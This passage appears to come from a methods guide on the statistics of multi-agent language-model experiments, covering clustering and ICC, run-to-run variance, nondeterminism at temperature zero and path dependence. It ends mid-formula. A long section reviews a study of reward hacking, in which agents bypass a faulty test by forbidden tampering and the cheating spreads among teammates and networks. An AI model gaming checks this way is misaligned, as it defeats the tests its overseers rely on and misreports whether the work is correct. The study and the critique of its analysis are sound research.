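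The design also affects how researchers should spend their budget. Suppose they compare 40 lone agents with 8 teams of five, total variance is equal in both conditions, and the ICC within teams is 0.2. The standard error of the difference is 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 in an analysis that ignores the teams. Doubling the number of teams would reduce the standard error from 0.26 to 0.22, while adding an unlimited number of lone agents instead would reduce it only to 0.21.

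### Vaid's experiments on cheating

The largest recent study of influence among agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), includes some experiments that need a correction for clustering and others that do not. Vaid ran 17 experiments and wrote down the design and analysis of each in advance. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test by forbidden means.

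The study's total of 20,111 agents is a count of submissions, because it includes each agent once per round. In Experiment 2, 408 agents worked for three rounds and contributed 1,224 submissions. The large networks of Experiment 14 contributed 9,167 submissions from only 2,292 agents.

In Experiment 2, teams of 4 and 16 shared a record of their members' submissions, which an automatic check labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated, compared with 7% of lone agents in Experiment 1. Being in a team may have encouraged cheating, but so may a sentence that only the team instructions contained, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Experiment 3 gave this sentence to lone agents and removed it for agents in teams.

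| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Lone agent | 7% | 44% (30 of 68) |
| Team member, empty record | 6% (4 of 68) | 33% (133 of 408) |

The sentence accounts for the gap, and team membership adds nothing to it. No model for clustered data would have revealed this, because the problem lay in what the agents were told in the two conditions.

#### Experiments with fixed records

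In Experiments 3 to 6 and 9, the record was a planted file containing code from an agent that had cheated in Experiment 2. Vaid changed one feature of the file or the accompanying chat at a time. Each agent worked in a private copy of the task and read the same prepared material as others in its condition, so no live agent influenced another. The agents' answers are therefore separate observations once the analysis accounts for the problem each agent worked on, as Vaid did by comparing conditions within problems.

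These experiments are good evidence of how one agent responds to what it reads, but they don't show how far cheating spreads when each agent's answer becomes the next agent's evidence. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut this to 68%. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated, but only 18 of 84 did so after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat. In a different set-up, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

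#### Experiments with live interaction

Agents did influence one another in the later rounds of Experiment 2 and in the networks. Once a teammate's accepted cheat was in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures appear to come from the live teams, where an agent saw a cheat only if a teammate had cheated on the same problem. A problem that tempts one agent probably tempts the others, so the shared problem could explain part of the gap. When Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in Experiment 16, going from none to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for the same model. That 52-point increase is still very large, but much smaller than the 90-point gap in the first comparison.

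Experiment 14 used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had 191 live agents, one planted agent that cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents that submitted honest code. Each live agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings.

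Each of these percentages covers 764 live agents in only four networks. The article doesn't report an ICC for the networks. If we assume 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 190 × 0.05 = 10.5, and the 764 agents provide about as much information as 73 independent ones. The standard error of the 18-point difference rises from 2.0 to 6.6 points, so the difference is 2.7 standard errors instead of about 9. At an assumed ICC of 0.2, it would be only 1.4 standard errors. The true ICC could be high, since cheating that becomes established early in one network may spread to most of its agents.

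Vaid's analysis does not include this source of uncertainty. The tests within each experiment allow for differences between problems. The pooled model has random intercepts, the counterpart of *a*ⱼ, for problems and for each combination of experiment and model, but none for teams or networks. This omission matters little where agents read fixed records, but it probably makes the uncertainty look too small in the live experiments.

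The number of submissions implies that eight networks worked on one problem and four on another. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating. The finding that cheating spreads through networks therefore comes from a single problem, and adding agents to each network would not show whether it holds for others. Vaid also found more cheating in randomly wired networks than in clustered ones (34% against 26%), but acknowledges that the design had little power to detect this difference. If the comparison covers only the four silent networks, two of each kind, a permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.33.

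The most quoted result is that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Most of the exposed agents had neighbours who started cheating during the run, not ones Vaid had assigned to cheat. In the first live round, about 84 of 764 agents (11%) cheated, but the four planted cheaters had at most 24 live neighbours between them, so at least 60 agents seem to have cheated without a cheating neighbour. In Experiment 13, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the record was empty. Some of what looks like contagion may therefore be a common reaction to a test that nobody could pass honestly.

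### Cheap groups and shared weights

Researchers who study people often have few groups because each one is hard to recruit. Groups of agents need only computing time, so a study can usually run the 16 groups that a multilevel model needs. It can also use small groups where the research question allows, which gives more information from the same number of agents. At an ICC of 0.2, 200 agents give about as much information as 42 independent agents when they are in groups of twenty, and as 111 when they are in groups of five. The number of runs needed also depends on how much the results vary when the same group is rerun.

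Because agents can be copied, it is also practical to put each one in several groups. Kenny (2023) explains in *Understanding Group Effects Using the Co-Partner Design* that when a group does badly, a handicap shared by the whole group and a single member who makes the others perform worse produce the same pattern of scores. Researchers can tell the two apart only if each member serves in several groups. Kenny analysed 45 golfers who played in 432 teams and attributed 68.7% of the variance in points to the golfer, 1.5% to the team and 0.1% to the partners. With AI, nine agents with different models or prompts could work in 12 teams of three, arranged so that each agent meets every other once. Unlike golfers, the agents can start each run with no memory of earlier partners.

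However, separate runs are not always independent. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), which covers 468 runs, one seed fixed the agents' starting opinions, their order and the networks that connected them, and all three models ran on the same networks. The study therefore does not count results that share a seed as independent replications.

Agents that run on one model also share its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that a model's separate answers may be independent draws from its distribution, but warns that treating them as independent participants exaggerates the sample size. The ICC cannot detect this problem if every group uses the same model, because a misconception in the weights affects all groups equally and adds nothing to the variance between them. A thousand runs could then give a very precise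 estimate that holds only for that model.

In Vaid's study, 16,129 of the 20,111 submissions came from a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other models responded differently. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% did when it contained one. With gpt-5.6-terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The relevant sample for a claim about AI agents in general is the eight models Vaid tested, six commercial and two small open ones.

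## Variation between runs and how many runs are needed

When the group is the unit of analysis, one run gives one observation of each outcome, however many agents take part. The number of runs a study needs depends on how much outcomes vary between runs and on how widely the researchers want their conclusion to apply.

### Where the variation comes from

Runs of the reservoir group with identical prompts can differ because of token sampling, hardware rounding and the order in which messages arrive. Tools add variation, for example when a search returns new pages or times out.

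Failed calls to the model are easy to miss. In the supply-chain game in *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four agents each run one company, from the retailer to the supplier. When a call failed, the software recorded an order of zero and a broken rule, as if the agent had chosen both. This happened in 22 of 288 decisions by one model. Amar now counts such failures separately. Researchers can also score a failed call as a wrong answer, since a user would get no answer either. But in a group, a failed call also changes what the other agents do next.

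### Why temperature zero does not remove it

At temperature 0, a model always picks the token with the highest score. Computing each score involves adding many numbers, and the computer rounds as it goes, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

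*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, a 2026 paper on this problem, explains that fast software chooses the order in which it adds numbers based on the shape of the computation, which changes when it processes several requests together. The order affects rounding and can change which token wins when two have nearly equal scores. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines names changing server load as the main cause (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). A user's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

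Batch size can change a model's answer, but the effect is irregular. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which a Qwen3 model answered one prompt alone and in batches. Its answer in a batch of 8 differed from the answer it gave alone, starting at the 58th token, while its answers in batches of 32 and 128 were identical to it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Across these combinations, one model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points at a common 16-bit precision, but almost none at 32-bit precision.

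Agents take many steps, and two runs of the same task can diverge at any of them. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), three models each completed 60 pairs of runs at temperature 0 with identical prompts and tools. Both runs used the same number of steps and the same number of tokens in only 46, 32 and 31 of each model's 60 pairs.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also change what a study measures. One coding agent solved 31.4% of its tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Researchers who want to know how a group performs in use should run it at the temperature its users will choose.

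### How much runs differ

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the 31.4% and 20.4% figures in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the largest of these studies. They tested three models, each with two sets of agent software and two temperature settings. Each of the 12 configurations attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of each configuration's ten passes through the tasks differed in score by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between passes was 0.7 to 1.8 points and was no smaller at temperature 0. A new agent that beats an old one by two points in a single pass may therefore be no better.

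Averaging over 500 tasks hides most of the variation between runs. One configuration solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the outcome varied between attempts for about 37% of tasks.

The runs diverged early. For one agent, the first difference came at a median of token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a model wrote the same 93 tokens, then "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

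All of these agents worked alone. In a group, a small early difference in one agent's work can also spread through its messages and change what other agents write. But groups do not necessarily vary more than single agents, because a majority vote among independent agents averages out some of their differences. How much a group's results vary probably depends a great deal on how the group is organised.

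In Amar's supply chain, a group amplified small differences. The main outcome is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand, so a ratio of 1 means the company adds no variation of its own. Amar played the games twice with the same prompts, settings and seeds. The seeds fixed customer demand but not the model's sampling. In the games with a fire at the supplier's plant, no calls failed, yet the supplier's ratio for one seed was 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second.

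Variation between runs was enough to change the conclusion about the fire's effect. In the first set of games, the factory's average ratio was 63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it, although some calls had failed in the games without the fire. In the second set, the fire appeared to raise the average from 17.1 to 99.4. Each average came from only three seeds.

Other agents vary little between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer tasks with five seeds. It got full credit on 42 tasks with every seed and on 6 tasks with none, so only 2 tasks had mixed results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore warns against using a variance estimate from another model or set of tasks.

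A pilot study can supply the estimate, but it can't be very small. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed one after three runs, and about 0.8 to 1.3 times after 30.

### Dividing runs among tasks

Suppose a study covers *I* tasks with *R* runs each. Let *σ*²(task) be the variance of the tasks' true failure rates, and *σ*²(run) the average variance between runs of the same task. The mean over all runs then has variance

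*σ*²(task)/*I* + *σ*²(run)/(*I* × *R*).

More runs per task shrink only the second term, because they reveal nothing about tasks outside the study. Suppose the reservoir group reaches a wrong consensus in 30% of runs, with *σ*²(task) = 0.05 and *σ*²(run) = 0.16. Researchers who can afford 600 runs could divide them in several ways:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Task term | Run term | Standard error |
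| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 20 | 30 | 0.00250 | 0.00027 | 5.3 points |
| 60 | 10 | 0.00083 | 0.00027 | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 3 | 0.00025 | 0.00027 | 2.3 points |
| 600 | 1 | 0.00008 | 0.00027 | 1.9 points |

The usual formula for independent runs gives 1.9 points for every row. With 20 tasks, this would make the confidence interval almost three times too narrow.

One run per task gives the most precise mean, but researchers cannot tell an unstable group from one that always fails on the same questions. They need at least two runs per task to separate the two variances. New tasks also take work to write and check. If adding a task takes *c* times the resources of a run, the best number of runs per task is the square root of *c* × *σ*²(run)/*σ*²(task). With *c* = 20 and the variances above, this is 8.

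The task term applies only if the study is meant to represent other tasks. A water company that cares about one reservoir should use all its runs on that reservoir. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) takes this approach to coding agents, with 52 runs per pairing on a single task, to show the whole distribution of outcomes.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how much of the variation in single agents' results came from differences between tasks and how much from differences between runs. The questions came from GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and FRAMES, which requires facts from several documents. Most agents answered each question 64 times. With questions as the clusters, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. They recommend 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones, because their ICC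 estimates had settled by those numbers of runs.

This advice is about estimating the ICC. To estimate accuracy, Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend adding questions before runs. Even for the ICC, 32 runs may be more than necessary. They calculate the variance between questions from each question's average score, which still contains some random variation between runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, their estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. The variation between runs alone would lower the estimate from about 0.48 to 0.30. The formula with MSB and MSW in the previous section subtracts this variation, so a few runs per question avoid most of the bias if there are many questions.

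An agent can have a higher ICC than another agent and still be less consistent between runs. Mustahsan and colleagues describe GPT-5, which had an ICC of 0.63 on GAIA questions, as more consistent than GPT-4o on the same questions. But their variances imply that two runs on the same question disagree about 19% of the time for GPT-5 and 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o has the lower ICC because it fails almost every question, which leaves little variance between questions. Studies should therefore report the variance between runs as well as the ICC.

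### Adding prompts, models and judges

Generalizability theory extends this split to every part of a study that researchers could have chosen differently. Psychologists developed it for tests in which scores depend on the questions, the raters and the occasion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies it to language models. A score can vary with the task, the wording of the prompt, the model, the judge that scores the output, and chance in each run. These factors can also interact, as when a wording makes only some tasks harder.

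For one model and one judge at a fixed temperature, a simplified version of Messing's formula for *I* tasks, *P* prompt wordings and *R* runs of each combination is

*σ*²(task)/*I* + *σ*²(prompt)/*P* + *σ*²(task × prompt)/(*I* × *P*) + *σ*²(run)/(*I* × *P* × *R*).

If a study uses only one wording, adding tasks or runs does not reduce the prompt term. Suppose rewording the reservoir group's instructions typically moves its failure rate by 5 points, so *σ*²(prompt) is 0.0025, and that there is no interaction. With one wording and one run on each of 600 tasks, the standard error is 5.3 points instead of 1.9. Ten times as many tasks would lower it only to 5.0. Five wordings and 120 tasks, with one run of each combination, would lower it to 3.4 with the same total of 600 runs.

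Messing measured these components for single models. When three models judged whether answers were safe, their disagreements about particular answers made up 44% of the variance, while prompt wording contributed less than 5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, differences between questions contributed 43%, interactions between questions and models 21%, and random variation between runs 20%. Prompt wording alone contributed 0.5%. A language model wrote Messing's prompt variants as paraphrases, so the shares for wording are probably lower bounds. Changes in content can matter far more. Adding one sentence to Vaid's instructions raised cheating among lone agents from 7% to 44%.

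Ordinary 95% confidence intervals from a single configuration contained the average over all configurations 93% of the time on MMLU, 80% for the safety judgements and 49% for ratings of political ideology. Messing suggests a pilot with at least 30 tasks, three wordings and five runs of each combination. In two tests of such pilots, the predicted variance for the full study was 6% off in one and 26% too low in the other. Both pilots gave the correct largest component of variance. They reused part of the full study's data, so a new pilot might do worse.

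### Locating variation inside the group

Messing also describes how variance accumulates when agents work in sequence. The variance of the last agent's output is its average variance for a fixed input plus the variance from differences between inputs.

Suppose the wrong figure reaches agent 1 unchallenged in 20% of runs. Agent 1 then gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 5% in the other runs. The overall failure rate is 16%, with a variance of 0.134. Of this variance, 0.086 comes from randomness in how agent 1 writes its answer, and 0.048, or 36%, comes from differences in what the other agents sent it. Researchers can estimate the two parts by saving the messages just before agent 1 answers and rerunning only that step many times. This takes much less compute than repeating whole runs, but all the repeats from one saved conversation still count as one run.

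Differences between agents in a single run may not reflect stable traits of those agents. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) had copies of one model drive 22 simulated cars around a circular road, adjusting their speeds every half second. Within a run, some cars tended to speed up and others to slow down, but none of the cars kept the same tendency across five runs with different seeds.

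If each car's tendency were a coin toss in every run, one car in 16, or about 1.4 cars, would still keep the same direction in all five runs by chance. If each car had a stable style that showed in 90% of runs, about 13 cars would. The result therefore rules out strong, lasting personalities but not weak ones. Qi and Guan conclude that the differences emerge within a run, as chance variation in single decisions changes the traffic that cars respond to later.

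A researcher who reads only one reservoir transcript could mistake chance behaviour for an agent's usual behaviour. Agent 4 may question every figure in that run only because it happened to open the shared report first. To call it the group's sceptic, the researcher has to find that it behaves this way across many runs.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new prompt lowers the rate of wrong consensus from 30% to 20%. They use the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and they want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is

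(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold. The 0.84 comes from the power, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The bracket with 0.30 and 0.20 adds the variances of the two conditions, and the last term is the squared difference. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs:

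| Rates to tell apart | Runs per condition |
| :- | :- |
| 30% and 10% | about 60 |
| 30% and 20% | about 290 |
| 30% and 25% | about 1,250 |

With 30 runs per condition, the chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% is only about 15%. The observed difference would have to be at least about 22 percentage points to count as significant, so a study that did detect the fall would report one more than twice as large as the true fall.

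The 290 runs must be independent. If each condition has its own tasks with ten runs each, and the variances are the same as in the allocation example, the ICC is 0.24 and the design effect is 3.1, so each condition needs about 910 runs. Using the same tasks in both conditions cancels out differences in task difficulty, which lowers the number to about 220 if the prompt helps equally on every task. If it helps on some tasks and harms on others, the study needs more tasks.

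Bjarnason and colleagues made a similar calculation for whole benchmarks. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. On 500 tasks, 9 passes are 4,500 runs per agent. These numbers apply to improvements on those 500 tasks, because the standard deviation between passes doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks.

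Studies of groups often use only a few seeds. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) used 5 to 24 per condition. That can be enough when each seed covers many tasks or the outcome varies little, but it is too few to distinguish rates as close as 30% and 20% on a yes-or-no outcome. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* used three seeds and checked whether an effect had the same direction in all of them. If there were no real effect, all three would still agree a quarter of the time, or in about 9 of the study's 36 combinations of model, topic and network.

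These calculations compare average rates, so when runs end in one of two very different states, researchers should also count how many end in each.

### Generalising to other models and prompts

Even 10,000 runs of one model with one prompt provide evidence only about that combination. Suppose a warning lowers the rate of wrong consensus by 10 percentage points on average across models, but the effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 8 points. The effect in a single model could plausibly be anything from a 26-point fall to a 6-point rise, and more runs of that model would only estimate its own effect more precisely.

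With four models, the standard error of the average effect is at least 4 points. Because the researchers must estimate the variation between models from only four values, the 95% interval extends about 13 points either way, so it would include zero even if the observed average were 10 points. The calculation also assumes that the models are a random sample. Messing instead treats models as fixed choices, since there is no meaningful population to draw them from. Researchers who follow this approach report a result for each named model and do not claim that it holds for AI agents in general.

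Prompts are easier to sample, because researchers can write many versions of the same instructions, but rewording tests only one kind of change. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) also changed the environment that single agents worked in. In programming tasks, for example, they renamed variables or moved the problem description into a simulated issue tracker that the agent had to query. Agents that coped well with rewording often failed after such changes, even when they had the knowledge to solve the task. A comparable test for the reservoir group would put the daily use in a spreadsheet instead of a report, or divide the same facts among different agents.

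## Path dependence and groups that start alike but end differently

Rerunning a group shows how widely its outcomes vary, but not when each run's outcome was settled. Path dependence is the degree to which early events in a run determine how it ends. It is strong when agents respond to one another's choices, because a small early lead for one option then attracts further support.

### The Pólya urn

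The simplest model of self-reinforcement is an urn with one black ball and one red ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw makes the colour drawn more likely next time. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, George Pólya used the model to describe the spread of infectious disease, among other things.

The probability of drawing black, black and then red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The other two orders with two black draws have the same probability, so the chance of exactly two black draws in three is 1/4. The chances of zero, one and three black draws are also 1/4 each. In general, after *n* draws, every number of black draws from 0 to *n* has probability 1/(*n* + 1). The share of black balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. As *Finite Markov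 chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) explains, the first few draws largely determine this value, and a fresh urn settles at a different one.

Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 times from one urn and 70% of the draws are black. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 69.1% to 70.9%. This is a good estimate of where this urn will settle, but the next urn is just as likely to settle near 20% as near 70%. The 10,000 draws are only one observation of where urns settle. Because the correlation between two draws from the same urn is 1/3, the design-effect formula shows that these 10,000 draws estimate the average over all urns about as precisely as three independent draws.

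Early draws matter less if the urn starts with more balls. With ten of each colour, 95% of urns settle between about 29% and 71% black.

A group of agents would behave like this urn if each new message repeated a figure picked at random from the earlier messages. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes a model that is closer to agents that conform more readily. If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls, three black balls and one red give black a 90% chance instead of 75%. From some point on, such an urn produces only one colour, so its share of black balls approaches either 0 or 1, and a group of this kind likewise ends in one of two states. The plain urn's share can settle anywhere in between.

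### Rerunning whole histories

Outside the laboratory, a song succeeds or fails only once, so nobody can see how else it might have fared. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created several histories at once. They recruited 14,341 people for two experiments in which participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. In each experiment, about 1,400 people chose without seeing what others had done. The rest joined one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each and saw how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

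The independent group shows how much people like each song when they cannot copy one another, and differences between the eight worlds show how far success depends on chance. The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share across all 28 pairs of worlds. If a song has 10% of downloads in four worlds and 2% in the other four, 16 of the 28 pairs differ by 8 points, so its unpredictability is 4.6 points.

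Two groups of 700 would differ slightly even if nobody influenced anyone. To measure this difference, Salganik and colleagues made the independent group twice as large as a world. They then split it into random halves 1,000 times and compared the two halves each time. In both experiments, the worlds differed from one another more than the halves did. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result could occur.

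Unpredictability was higher in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity instead of in a random grid. This comparison is less reliable because the experiments ran one after the other and had different participants. Women made up 36% of participants in the first experiment and 74% in the second.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the design with 13 language models. For each model, they ran one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents who acted one after another. Agents in all 16 saw recommendation counts, and in eight of them the list was also sorted by those counts. Each agent picked four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend.

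Seeing the counts made outcomes less predictable for every model. Outcomes were on average more than twice as unpredictable for the eight models without a reasoning mode as for the people in the 2006 study, but only modestly more unpredictable for the five reasoning models. With sorted lists, outcomes for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than for people. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to be less affected by the counts, so newer models may do better. The comparison with people is loose because people heard the songs and could sample as many as they wanted.

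An early lead also lasted longer among agents. For all 13 models, when lists were sorted, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the independent world did. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half to see whether later choices moved closer to the independent ranking. Later choices moved closer in 15 of the 16 human worlds, but among agents with sorted lists the average change was close to zero. The agents might still have corrected themselves in a longer sequence.

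Researchers can apply the same design to questions with a known answer. For the reservoir group, each run is a world, and five agents who answer separately are the independent condition. Comparing the runs with one another measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and comparing them with the separate agents shows whether discussion moves the group in a consistent direction. Both comparisons are necessary because all the runs could agree and still be wrong.

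### Reporting end states

When the distribution of outcomes has two peaks, the mean can be a result that hardly ever occurs. Suppose researchers run the reservoir group 40 times and count how many of the five agents end with the wrong figure.

| Agents with the wrong figure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Runs | 21 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 13 |

The mean is 2.0, but only one run ended with two agents in error. If a new prompt lowered the mean to 1.5, four runs that would have ended unanimously wrong might now end unanimously right, or many groups might have one fewer agent in error. A water company would care much more about the first change.

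A study should therefore show the whole distribution and the share of runs in each end state. If a run with at most one agent in error counts as a right consensus, one with two or three as a split, and one with four or five as a wrong consensus, the shares are 57.5%, 5% and 37.5%. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* reports results this way, giving the number of runs in classes such as "consensus", "one-sided" and "diverse".

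The entropy of the end states summarises how hard it is to predict where a run will end:

*H* = −∑ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of runs in each state. *H* is 0 if every run ends in the same state and 1 bit if two states are equally common. In the example it is 1.21 bits, which is equivalent to 2^1.21, or 2.3, equally likely end states. Entropy does not depend on which state is the right one, so a group that is wrong in 95% of runs has the same entropy as one that is right in 95%. It also tends to come out too low when there are few runs. For two equally common states, ten runs give an average estimate of 0.92 bits instead of 1.

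Researchers should define the end states before they see the results and use the same definitions for every group. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents, that answered two-option mathematics questions or reacted to political statements. They scored each agent's opinion from −1 to +1. An average near zero can mean that most agents are undecided or that two committed camps cancel out, so the researchers also computed the average squared opinion, which they call conviction. It is low in undecided communities and high in polarised ones.

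El and colleagues set the boundaries between the three states (indifference, polarisation and consensus) separately for each model and type of question, so that the states were about equally common. On mathematics questions, a community with an average opinion of 0.6 and conviction of 0.95 counts as a consensus if its agents run on GPT-4o mini, but as polarised if they run on a Gemma model. Researchers can therefore use these classes to track how communities of one model change over the rounds, but not to compare how often different models reach consensus.

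### Branching from a saved run

The distribution of end states does not show when a run's fate was decided. To find out, researchers can save a run at step *t* and continue it many times from that point with fresh random numbers. Each continuation is a branch. Let *Y* be 1 if the group ends with the right answer and 0 if it does not. The share of branches that succeed estimates E[*Y* | history], the probability of success given everything that happened up to step *t*. The share of outcome variance fixed by then is

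Var(E[*Y* | history]) / Var(*Y*).

This index is 0 if every history leaves the same chance of success, and 1 if each history already guarantees success or failure.

Suppose agent 4 opens the correct report early in half of the runs. Those runs succeed with probability 0.95, and the others with probability 0.25. The overall success rate is 0.60, so Var(*Y*) is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The two probabilities each lie 0.35 from the average, so the variance between histories is 0.35², or 0.1225. Dividing this by 0.24 gives 0.51, so about 51% of the variance is fixed at that point, and later events account for the rest.

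For the long-run share of black balls in the Pólya urn, the index after *n* draws is exactly *n*/(*n* + 2). The first draw accounts for a third of the variance, the first two for half, the first ten for 83% and the first hundred for 98%. Researchers can estimate a similar curve for a group by branching at several steps. The true index never falls as a run goes on, because a longer history includes the shorter one. If it rises sharply between two steps, the messages between them are worth reading closely. To test whether one of those messages caused the rise, researchers can change it in the saved run and branch again.

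The estimate needs many histories as well as many branches, because branches from one saved run give no information about how the probability of success varies between histories. With only a few branches per history, the index is biased upward, because chance makes the observed success rates differ more than the true ones. These are the values that researchers would get on average from a large number of histories:

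| Branches per history | True share 51% | True share 0% |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 2 | 76% | 50% |
| 5 | 61% | 20% |
| 20 | 53% | 5% |

Researchers can remove most of this bias by computing *q*(1 − *q*)/(*m* − 1) for each history, where *q* is the observed success rate and *m* is the number of branches, and subtracting the average from the variance of the observed rates. The corrected index is the ICC with saved histories as the clusters, so it divides variance as the components for tasks and runs do. All the histories must come from the same task, because differences in difficulty between tasks would otherwise make the outcome look fixed before the agents had done anything.

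A saved run must include each agent's context, unread messages, shared files and the state of any tools. If the agents use a live website that has changed since the save, the branches no longer start from the same point.

### Groups that run without sampling randomness

If a group repeats itself exactly, every branch ends the same way, and the index is undefined because *Y* has no variance. Such a group may still be sensitive to tiny differences in its input. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, set up committees of five agents on a single processor so that exact reruns produced identical transcripts. The agents discussed a choice among three policies for 20 rounds. The researchers then gave the committees 20 versions of each scenario that differed only in wording or format. The committees' preferences grew further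 apart over the rounds, and their final decisions often differed.

Decisions also changed between versions when the agents each gave one independent judgement without discussion, though often less. Discussion therefore seems to have amplified a sensitivity to wording that the agents already had. Giving agents a shorter memory of earlier arguments slowed the divergence in all four scenarios in which Shimao and colleagues tried it.

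Differences in the input can also arise by accident. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), the agents had new names in each run, and these names appeared in the conversation. Runs differed even at temperature 0, and the paper attributes this partly to the names and to the way later messages built on earlier ones.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, looked for the points where such a committee is easiest to divert. The margin is the gap in score between the token the model picks at temperature 0 and the runner-up. When it is small, a slight change inside the model can reverse the choice. They selected tokens with small and large margins from a run of a committee using a small Qwen model, then replayed the run and changed the model's internal representation of the text at one of these tokens.

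All 1,280 replays without a change matched the original. After a change at a low-margin token, the text diverged within the next ten tokens in 604 of 4,480 trials, or 13.5%. After a change at a high-margin token, it diverged in none of 2,240 trials. Some changes were as large as the model's full internal state, and without the two largest sizes the low-margin rate was 4.4%. The trials came from only five messages, so they are far from 4,480 independent observations. But changes at low-margin tokens led to divergence more often in all five, and also in ten further messages from other scenarios.

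Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 of the low-margin branches to the end of the discussion. The text remained different in all 15, and the final decision changed in three. The researchers chose these branches because the text had already diverged, so 3 in 15 is not an estimate of how often a small disturbance changes a decision in practice. They also did not test a single agent in the same way, so the study does not show that groups are more fragile than lone agents.

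### Predicting where a group will end

If small events can redirect a run, predicting its course from the starting point should be difficult. El and colleagues tested how far such predictions can go. Their agents exchanged messages for eight rounds over a fixed network, in which each connection was either friendly or unfriendly. The researchers adapted a model that physicists use for magnets. In it, the probability that an agent gives one of the two answers in the next round is

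*σ*(*aF* + *bU* + *g*),

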